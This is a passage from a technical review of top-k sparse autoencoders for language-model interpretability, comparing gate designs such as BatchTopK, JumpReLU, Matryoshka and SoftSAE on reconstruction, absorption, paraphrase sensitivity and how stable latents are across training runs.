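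A second statistic, the AUROC, is more trustworthy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dropout had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers. Calculating it from the eight groups would give about 0.90 at layer 8, so the reported 0.728 presumably leaves out latents that were never on. Margins therefore predict dropouts, but less sharply than the 94.1% suggests. They would also predict dropouts without competition between latents, as they did in a JumpReLU SAE.

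Crowding at the cutoff predicts sensitivity poorly in other comparisons. At width 12,288 and k = 128, raising the training data from 200,000 to 10 million activation vectors reduced the share of inputs with a tiny margin from 66.5% to 54.0%. Sensitivity fell from 0.793 to 0.585, although it should have risen if crowding were the main cause of low sensitivity.

The test is also unusual because the SAEs learned from the activation vectors of single tokens, but Huang and colleagues tested them on the average vector of up to 64 tokens, which blends the features of a whole passage. Of the rare latents active on a text, 69% stayed active on its paraphrase, but 45% were also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. No latent in this group is active on more than 5% of tokens, so the averaged vectors seem to activate much the same latents whatever the text is about. This makes it hard to know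 how often the same latents would drop out on a single token.

Checks on other models don't isolate the effect of k. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity fell from 0.987 to 0.929 when width and k both quadrupled. In Gemma-2-9B, sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647 when width quadrupled and k stayed at 64.

### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by adding a ranking loss to the reconstruction loss. For each latent i that is active on the original text, they compare its score on the paraphrase with those of the R strongest latents that the gate rejected there:

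$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max\big(0,\ \gamma - a_i(x') + B_R(x')\big)\Big]$$

$$B_R(x') = \log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=k+1}^{k+R} e^{a_{(j)}(x')}\Big)$$

$B_R$ is a smooth average of the R rejected scores, weighted toward the highest. The loss is zero if latent i's score exceeds this average by at least γ = 0.01. Otherwise, training raises the latent's score on the paraphrase or lowers the rejected scores.

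They compared this with several other losses at width 12,288 and k = 128:

| Added loss | Sensitivity of rare latents | Margin below 0.01 | Mean squared error | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Same latents active on both texts | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Wider margin everywhere | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Ranking | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |

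They had used these test texts to choose λ and R, so the fairer result comes from 856 new texts, where sensitivity rose 8.8 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555. All 16 settings of λ and R they tried on the first set also improved sensitivity, by 4.9 to 12.3 points.

The ranking loss left the share of tiny margins unchanged, while the loss that widened the margins made sensitivity worse. Latents can therefore be more reliable even when many activations are close to the cutoff, as long as the same latents stay above it.

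But the repaired latents also became more active on unrelated texts. In a separate comparison, the share that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, and the share active on an unrelated paraphrase rose from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from latents staying active more readily in general, and they became only slightly better at distinguishing meanings. The ranking loss also had little effect in other models, adding 1.7 points in Qwen and subtracting 0.8 points in Gemma.

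### Short training and changed wording

The SAEs in these tests had very little training. Their main training set had 10 million activation vectors, but each SAE trained for at most 20,000 steps of 256 vectors, so it could process only about 5 million. Researchers often train on a hundred times as many. Sensitivity was still falling as the training set grew, so we can't tell where it would settle.

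An SAE's latents can still change substantially after its loss recovered is nearly as high as it will get. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% for 50 million. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already had nearly the same loss recovered as the fully trained ones.

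A paraphrase can also remove what a latent represents. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a pop group that "transcends language" becomes one that "surpasses language barriers", and a latent falls from rank 128 to 155. If that latent responds to the word "transcends", it should switch off. GPT-4o was instructed to use different words and sentence structure, so latents tied to wording will look unreliable in this test even if they work correctly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may encode such details.

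Other evidence suggests that many changes are systematic. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) added context to 1,000 prompts, reformatted them or made small edits, and recorded how the latents of 27 public SAEs responded. They picked latents that changed in a consistent direction on some variants. On new variants, these latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents from the same pool of large changes. Random reshuffling at a cutoff wouldn't produce such consistency.

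Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a test that handles wording better. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. If the passages all share a particular word, the new texts should contain it too. Human raters then judged some of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent, without knowing their source. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so most of the failures came from the latent rather than from the generated texts.

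In a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents, Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Most had good sensitivity, but 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. These 82 are easy to describe, but a researcher relying on their descriptions would expect them to activate in many places where they don't.

Their trends are the reverse of those in GPT-2. Sensitivity rose slightly with L0 and fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. Smaller SAEs of seven types, including top-k, showed the same trends with more noise. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had too few examples or didn't activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, so the groups compared across widths aren't similar.

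The choice of examples may explain why the effect of L0 differs. Ten of the 15 passages for each latent contained its strongest activations, which are usually far above any cutoff. A larger L0 can help on these passages by reducing absorption. Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations, and a larger k adds many of them.

### Is k too high or too low?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that researchers usually set L0 too low. They ask whether a latent's direction mixes several features, while sensitivity in the GPT-2 results measures whether a latent stays active across paraphrases. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict, although they seem to suggest different choices of L0. A latent near the cutoff can have exactly the right direction and still be inactive on some paraphrases, and one that mixes two features can be active on all of them.

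Average sensitivity can also fall at a large k without strong activations becoming less reliable. Raising k from 32 to 128 in a trained SAE keeps every latent that was in the top 32 on both texts, so the 32 strongest latents on the original are at least as likely to survive the gate on the other text. The average can still fall because it now includes 96 weaker latents. Retraining at each k also changes the dictionary, but a researcher worried about dropouts could use a larger k and ignore weak activations.

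The two purposes still conflict in practice, since one value of k has to serve both. The figures don't identify a compromise, because the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour comes from Gemma-2-2b, while the paraphrase tests stop at k = 128 on the much smaller GPT-2.

### Do different training runs find the same latents?

Even a latent that stays active across every paraphrase of a text may be missing when a researcher retrains the SAE from a different random initialization. To check, researchers look in the second SAE for a latent with a similar direction, usually one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

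Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents one to one and counted a pair as shared only if both their encoder and decoder directions were similar enough. Two top-k SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. For example, one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had an interpretability score of 0.865, but its closest counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10.

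Agreement falls as k rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three values of k on Pythia-70m, with 8,192 latents and 1 billion tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs:

| k | Stable latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
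| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at k = 256, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable. Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, so the gate kept half as many latents as there are dimensions. With that many active latents, quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well.

The decline also occurs at more ordinary values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 96 random starts at their main setting of k = 64. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

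| SAE | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k, k = 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| L1 penalty, L0 = 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

The L1 SAE is much more reproducible than the top-k SAEs, but it reconstructs worse than even the sparsest of them. More training helps, but only to a limit, and with k = 64 about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

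There are many unstable latents, but they matter less than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones activate rarely, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Automated descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

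As a group, the unstable latents also occupy a similar region of activation space in every run. SAEs may be describing that region with different sets of directions, much as two people can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. If so, the individual latents are partly arbitrary even though the region is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run.

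Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for measures from a single run that predict whether a latent is stable. The best was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. At k = 64 it predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often the latent activates. Combining six such measures gave an AUROC of 0.869.

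Latents in crowded regions were more stable than others, contrary to expectation. Matched latents from different SAEs activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. This suggests that crowding did not often cause latents to be matched with the wrong neighbour. However, all the SAEs saw the data in the same order, which probably made them more alike.

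Comparing runs can reveal a failure that automated interpretability scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high interpretability scores, but the share of stable latents collapsed. But stability doesn't prove that a latent is correct. When k is too small, training pushes every run on the same data to mix features in the same way, so the better agreement at small k may partly come from runs learning the same wrong latents.

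## Do gates with a flexible k solve these problems?

A top-k gate activates as many latents for a full stop as for a word in a dense technical sentence. If a token has fewer than k features, the gate fills the spare slots with low-scoring latents, and if it has more, the gate drops some of them. Researchers have proposed gates that let the number of active latents vary between tokens, and training methods that let one SAE work with more than one value of k.

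### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of training tokens. For a batch of b tokens, the gate keeps the b × k largest scores across the batch and sets the rest to zero. The average is still k latents per token, but any one token can have more or fewer.

Take two tokens and k = 2, with perpendicular directions of length 1 and correct scores:

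| Token | Scores | Top-k keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Technical word | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2, 1.9 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 |

Both gates keep four scores, but the total squared error is 8.50 with top-k and 3.75 with BatchTopK. No other choice of four scores gives a lower error than BatchTopK's here, because the error is the sum of the squares of the scores that the gate removes.

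This rule is awkward once training is over, because a token's active latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch. In a batch made up only of such full stops, each one would keep two latents instead of one. A researcher who ran the SAE on a single sentence could get different latents from one who ran it on the same sentence inside a larger batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold. They take the smallest positive value that survives in each of many batches and average these values:

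$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the strength of latent j on token i of batch X. After training, the gate keeps every score above θ, whatever else is in the batch.

With a fixed threshold, L0 is only approximately k. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on CLIP, a model that represents images. The Gemma SAE with k = 160 had 150.6 active latents on average, and the CLIP SAE with k = 140 had 152.8.

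The threshold also stops latents from competing at the selection cutoff. A higher score for "travel" on a paraphrase can no longer turn "fame" off. But "fame" can still switch off if its own score falls from just above the threshold to just below it.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with k = 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK SAEs mostly had lower reconstruction error and downstream loss than top-k SAEs at the same L0. One BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

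The advantage was much smaller when Stępień and colleagues made the same comparison on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. Both gates explained 85.7% of the variance at k = 40 and 90.4% at k = 160, though BatchTopK did so with 4% to 6% fewer active latents. Giving every token the same k may therefore harm reconstruction less than the example above suggests. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they expect it to be similar because the two designs are so alike.

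### JumpReLU

BatchTopK applies one threshold to every latent, whereas a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each. If $a_i$ is the latent's score, its strength is

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Separate thresholds help when some latents have noisier scores than others. Suppose the score of a "country" latent reaches 1.5 on unrelated words, because its direction overlaps with many others, while the score of a "citation" latent never exceeds 0.2 on unrelated words. A shared threshold of 1.5 would miss weak citations, and one of 0.2 would switch "country" on for unrelated words.

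The training loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. This penalty counts latents instead of adding up their strengths, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. But the count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one that treats each jump as a short, steep ramp. Training can then adjust each threshold using the scores very close to it.

The researcher chooses λ and finds out afterwards what L0 it produces. To get L0 values near 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used λ = 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma. On GPT-2, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU in both reconstruction and downstream loss. On Gemma, it reconstructed better at every k but had the lower downstream loss only at k = 16.

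Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU's L0 unexpectedly stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ in the toy model with 50 features. They credit a training method from Anthropic. The simplicity of the toy data probably helps too. With perpendicular features and a correct dictionary, dropping a feature of strength s adds s² to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only λ, while adding an unnecessary latent doesn't reduce the error. Any λ well below the typical s² should then give roughly the true L0. A language model may have many weak features, in which case L0 would not stay near one value as λ changes.

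Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using 1 billion training tokens. At low L0, both had poor sparse probing results and unusually similar decoder directions, a sign of feature mixing. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better at probing, and its decoder directions became less alike than those of BatchTopK. They suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, since a high L0 seemed to be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU is therefore less affected when L0 is too high, but they believe that L0 is too low in most public SAEs.

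Google has used this gate in two large public collections. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, used JumpReLU, as Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*. Gemma Scope 2 kept it and added the penalty that pushes L0 toward a target. But Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope still offer separate SAEs at different L0 values, so users have to pick one.

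### One SAE for several values of k

Gao and colleagues' remedy for overfitting to k, which adds one eighth of the error at 4k to the training loss, is known as Multi-TopK. It covers two values of k. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, cover every value up to a maximum K with a method that they call HierarchicalTopK:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

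Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents. The training program adds the latents one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and measures the error after each addition. Each training step takes only about 1% longer than it does for an equally optimised top-k SAE. The strongest latent is part of all K reconstructions and the weakest is part of only one, so training favours a code whose first few latents account for most of the reconstruction.

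Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE on Gemma-2 2B, with 65,536 latents and K = 128. At L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, it explained at least as much variance as top-k and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each value. Measuring the error only at every eighth value of j worked just as well, but measuring it only at every 64th made reconstruction much worse below 128. Above 128, where HierarchicalTopK was not trained, BatchTopK performed better and kept improving up to an L0 of about 512.

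HierarchicalTopK also keeps more of the dictionary in use when a researcher lowers k after training. In an ordinary top-k SAE trained at k = 128, many latents fill only the lower ranks, so they almost never activate at k = 32. HierarchicalTopK had far fewer of these nearly dead latents.

HierarchicalTopK's automated interpretability score was about the same at L0 = 128 as at 32, whereas top-k and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower at 128. This is encouraging, but it comes from one language model and one automated score. HierarchicalTopK latents also tend to activate less often, and rarely active latents can be easier to describe.

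The loss may also encourage feature mixing. In the earlier example with features A and B, B is present on a fraction q of A's tokens, and A's latent has the direction $d_A + c\,d_B$. With two slots, B's own latent can supply the rest of B when B is present, but no latent can cancel the amount c that A's latent wrongly adds when B is absent. The average of the errors with one slot and with two is

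$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)c^2$$

which is lowest at c = q/(2 − q). At q = 0.5, A's latent then contains a third of B, although training with two slots alone would have put none there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 at about the same layer of the same model is roughly 200 to 300, depending on the gate. If they are right, every term in the K = 128 loss rewards mixing features. Balagansky and colleagues did not look for this mixing.

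### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, varies the width of the dictionary instead of k. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activation vector alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

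Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from only the active latents among the first m, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual loss against dead latents. The gate is BatchTopK with a single average k, so this design doesn't produce a single SAE that works at several values of k.

It is meant to prevent absorption, in which a specific latent also represents a general feature on some inputs and the general latent stays off. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If "short" absorbs the first-letter feature, the "starts with S" latent is off on that word. The full reconstruction is still perfect, but the one from the first 2,048 latents lacks both features. If the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, its squared error is 2. Keeping the general latent on would reduce the error to 1, so training encourages this.

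On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Downstream loss was about the same at larger L0 values, so the extra reconstruction error seems to do little harm to the language model's predictions.

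In a model trained on children's stories, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues followed one concept through SAEs of increasing width. With 300 latents, an ordinary SAE had a latent for female words that activated on "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", because "Lily" now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent too, but its general latent for female words still activated on "Lily".

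They also report large gains on SCR and TPP, but Chanin's audit found both measures unreliable. The probing results, in which Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 tested, are better evidence.

Stępień and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same layer with 16,384 latents. Each cell gives the fraction of variance explained, then the absorption rate:

| k | Top-k | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
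|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 / 0.255 | 0.831 / 0.317 | 0.818 / 0.105 | 0.821 / 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.857 / 0.275 | 0.857 / 0.267 | 0.845 / 0.056 | 0.846 / 0.226 |
| 80 | 0.882 / 0.159 | 0.882 / 0.116 | 0.869 / 0.015 | 0.874 / 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.904 / 0.060 | 0.904 / 0.064 | 0.892 / 0.004 | 0.891 / 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.927 / 0.048 | 0.928 / 0.072 | 0.914 / 0.110 | 0.920 / 0.029 |

Matryoshka training clearly reduces absorption up to k = 160. A larger k also reduces it. A plain top-k SAE with k = 160 has about as little absorption as a Matryoshka SAE with k = 40 and explains more variance, but it leaves four times as many latents to read. At k = 320, the Matryoshka SAE has the most absorption of the four. The results have no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise.

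Nesting also risks merging correlated features, because the first 2,048 latents amount to a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs tend to merge such features. This could be one reason the two studies with synthetic data disagree sharply about how well Matryoshka SAEs recover features.

A nested dictionary also doesn't reveal which concepts belong under which. Researchers usually call one latent the parent of another if it is active on nearly all of the second latent's tokens. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairs can pass this test without being related in meaning. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it happened to be weakly active on that latent's tokens. Another latent had no recognisable meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, and it passed as the parent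 of many others. Cao and colleagues found unrelated pairs in several kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. They therefore also require the parent's direction to resemble the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a separately trained classifier.

### Choosing k for each input

SoftSAE has a small second network that looks at each activation vector and predicts how many latents it needs:

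$$\hat{k} = k_{\max}\,\sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(x)\big)$$

The function σ squeezes the network's output to between 0 and 1, and Stępień and colleagues set $k_{\max}$ to twice the target average k. An ordinary top-k gate would block the gradient to this network, because it uses a whole number of latents and a small change in $\hat{k}$ usually leaves that number unchanged. So for most of training, Stępień and colleagues give every latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $\hat{k}$. For the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps, they freeze the small network and switch to a hard gate, because the SAE can otherwise store information in latents with tiny weights.

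Left alone, the small network would ask for as many latents as possible, since more latents reduce the error. A penalty keeps the average near k:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\Big(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\Big)$$

The penalty is almost zero while the average number of active latents per input is well below k, and rises about one for one with the average above k. One input can therefore have more active latents only if others have fewer.

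On Gemma-2-2B, SoftSAE explained less variance than plain top-k at every k in the table above. It used slightly fewer latents than its target, but this explains little of the gap at larger k. At k = 160, it had 152.7 active latents. By interpolation, top-k would lose only about 0.0015 of explained variance with that many, but the actual gap was 0.013. SoftSAE had less absorption than top-k in four of the five comparisons, though more than Matryoshka in all but the last. It took 6 hours to train instead of 2.5.

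Stępień and colleagues claim that SoftSAE selects "the right number of features for each concept". Their evidence is mainly examples. Pictures of one bird on a plain background get a small $\hat{k}$, while crowded scenes and pictures with writing get a large one. $\hat{k}$ clearly increases with some kind of complexity, but nobody knows the right number of features for these inputs.

Lee and colleagues try to calculate how many latents an input needs from the length of its activation vector. If all directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, then $\lVert z \rVert_2 = \lVert x \rVert_2$ (ignoring the offset). Their gate, called top-AFA for "approximate feature activation", adds latents from the strongest down until the length of z approximately matches that of x. An extra loss, $(\lVert z \rVert_2 - \lVert x \rVert_2)^2$, penalizes differences between the two lengths.

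Real directions overlap, so they prove a bound. If ε is the largest absolute inner product between any two of the n directions, then

$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}{1 + \varepsilon(n-1)} \;\le\; \lVert z \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}{1 - \varepsilon(n-1)}$$

The upper limit holds only if ε(n − 1) is less than 1. With the 12,288 latents that Lee and colleagues use on GPT-2's 768 dimensions, ε is at least about 0.035 however well training arranges the directions, so ε(n − 1) is at least 429. The theorem then gives no upper limit, and its lower limit is at most 1/430 of the squared length of x. Overlaps may cancel out well enough for the rule to work in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

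The rule also tends to keep too many latents. In the earlier example with coefficients 3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.4 and −0.5, the vector has length 4.22. The three large coefficients alone give a length of 4.17, but an exact match would require all five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that these SAEs seem to have a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.

Top-AFA had the lowest reconstruction error on two of the three GPT-2 layers tested. It improved on top-k only when the extra loss had a weight of 1/32. Other weights made it worse than top-k, and Lee and colleagues leave the reason open. The researcher no longer has to choose k, but must choose the loss weight, which is at least as delicate.

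### Penalties before the gate

Another approach keeps the ordinary top-k gate and changes the scores that enter it. A top-k SAE's reconstruction loss gives no gradient to scores that the gate rejects. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) test two penalties that do.

The first is an L1 penalty on the rejected scores only. It pushes a latent's score towards zero where the latent isn't among the k strongest, without shrinking the strengths that the decoder uses. The second penalises the ratio $\lVert a \rVert_1 / \lVert a \rVert_2$, where a is the list of scores after a ReLU. If m scores are equal and the rest are zero, this ratio is $\sqrt{m}$, so its square is a rough count of the latents that matter. For scores of 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.4, the count is 3.2. Doubling every score leaves the ratio unchanged.

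Both penalties apply only to latents that the gate selects at least once in the batch. Without this restriction, the penalties would push down latents that receive no gradient from reconstruction. In one test, removing the restriction raised the number of dead latents from 25 to 933 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues tested vision models only. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. These are the results on the Open Images collection at k = 64:

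| Model | Measure | Top-k alone | Penalty on rejected scores | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Variance explained | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.767 |
| CLIP | Monosemanticity | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2 | Variance explained | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.759 |
| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| ViT | Variance explained | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.720 |
| ViT | Monosemanticity | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

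The penalty on rejected scores consistently helps more with monosemanticity. The images that activate each latent also shared a single label more often. This is a useful check because the monosemanticity score relies on the same vision model that the SAE decomposes.

Both penalties also reduced overfitting to k. When the researchers kept more latents than in training, the error of the plain top-k SAE rose, while the error of the two SAEs trained with penalties barely changed. When they kept fewer, only the ratio penalty helped.

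These SAEs decompose one vector per image, and the results may not carry over to language models, where neighbouring tokens differ greatly in how much information they contain. The first penalty would be easy to try in language models, and so would checking whether lower rejected scores also make latents more reliable under paraphrase. In GPT-2, simply widening the margin at the cutoff made them less reliable.

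### What changing the gate leaves in place

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and SoftSAE all let k vary from token to token. HierarchicalTopK largely removes the need for a separate training run for each k. But someone still has to set an overall budget, whether as an average k, a maximum K or a penalty weight, and if that budget is too small, training still rewards the wrong latents.

A flexible gate can move latents from simple tokens to complex ones, but it can't make up for an average that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy SAE had a BatchTopK gate, which can give more latents to some inputs than to others, and it still learned mixed latents. Even with the correct width and average L0, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the equally common features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data.

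These designs also don't ensure that training finds the same latents each time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the useful latents from Matryoshka training can differ across runs and sparsity levels.

The clearest improvement on language models, the drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, came from a change in the loss rather than the gate, since the Matryoshka SAE and its baseline both used BatchTopK. The new loss made the full reconstruction slightly worse, so a researcher choosing between the two by their sparsity–reconstruction curves would have picked the baseline, which had about ten times as much absorption.

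## What can be concluded when a top-k decomposition is used to inspect a model?

Suppose an inspector runs a text through a language model and passes one activation vector through a top-k SAE. The result is a short list of active latents, each with a description. The inspector might conclude that a concept is present because its latent is active, or absent because its latent is inactive. They might also conclude that changing the latent would change how the model handles the concept, or that the active latents explain the model's output. These conclusions need different kinds of evidence.

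### "The latent is active, so the concept is present"

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested latents as detectors on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. On one task, a single latent distinguished ChatGPT text from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The test used the last token of each text, and in this dataset the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Anyone who labelled this latent "AI-generated text" would misclassify a lot of human writing.

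The automated description of a latent is sometimes wrong even when the latent detects a specific concept well. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Even when a latent is accurate, its activation can be weak evidence that a rare concept is present. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a concept occurs in 1 text in 1,000, and that its latent is active on 90% of those texts and on 1% of all others. Then only about 8% of the texts that activate the latent contain the concept. An SAE latent can give much stronger evidence. Activation of the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied multiplied the odds of Arabic by more than 3,000, compared with 90 in the made-up case.

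### "No latent is active, so the concept is absent"

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent for mentions of living rooms. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after they translated the test texts into French. When they translated the phrase "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and did not activate on the French one.

A latent can also stay inactive when a concept is present, even if its direction closely matches the concept's. Bal tested this in a synthetic model that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction, presented the feature alone 500 times, and recorded whether the latent ever activated. In an SAE with k = 4, all 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, but two of those latents never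 activated for their features.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, saying that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.9 bar had latents that never activated. This figure comes from an SAE with k = 13, in which 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated. But on average only 11% of features passed the bar at k = 13, so few of those 17 latents can have been matched to features that passed. When Bal repeated the experiment, three of the 18 features that passed had latents that never activated. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a lower bar of 0.5, and one of the seven matched latents never activated.

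All five failures in the repeated experiment had the same cause. The synthetic model stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had a latent for one of them. Bal's similarity measure ignores sign, so this latent also counted as the best match for the opposite feature. When that opposite feature is present, the latent's score is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. A measure that respected sign would have counted none of the five as matches. The experiment shows that an inspector who finds a latent with the right direction still has to check that it activates when the concept is present. It doesn't show that the SAEs lost these features, because Bal checked only the closest latent for each feature and a different one may have responded.

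A latent might also be off because a more specific latent has absorbed the feature, a paraphrase has pushed the latent below the selection cutoff, or the concept lies in the part of the activation vector that the SAE leaves out. With a top-k gate, the inspector can at least check the latent's score before the gate. If that score is positive and just below the k-th largest, the latent's absence from the list is very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

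### Do latents detect concepts better than simple classifiers?

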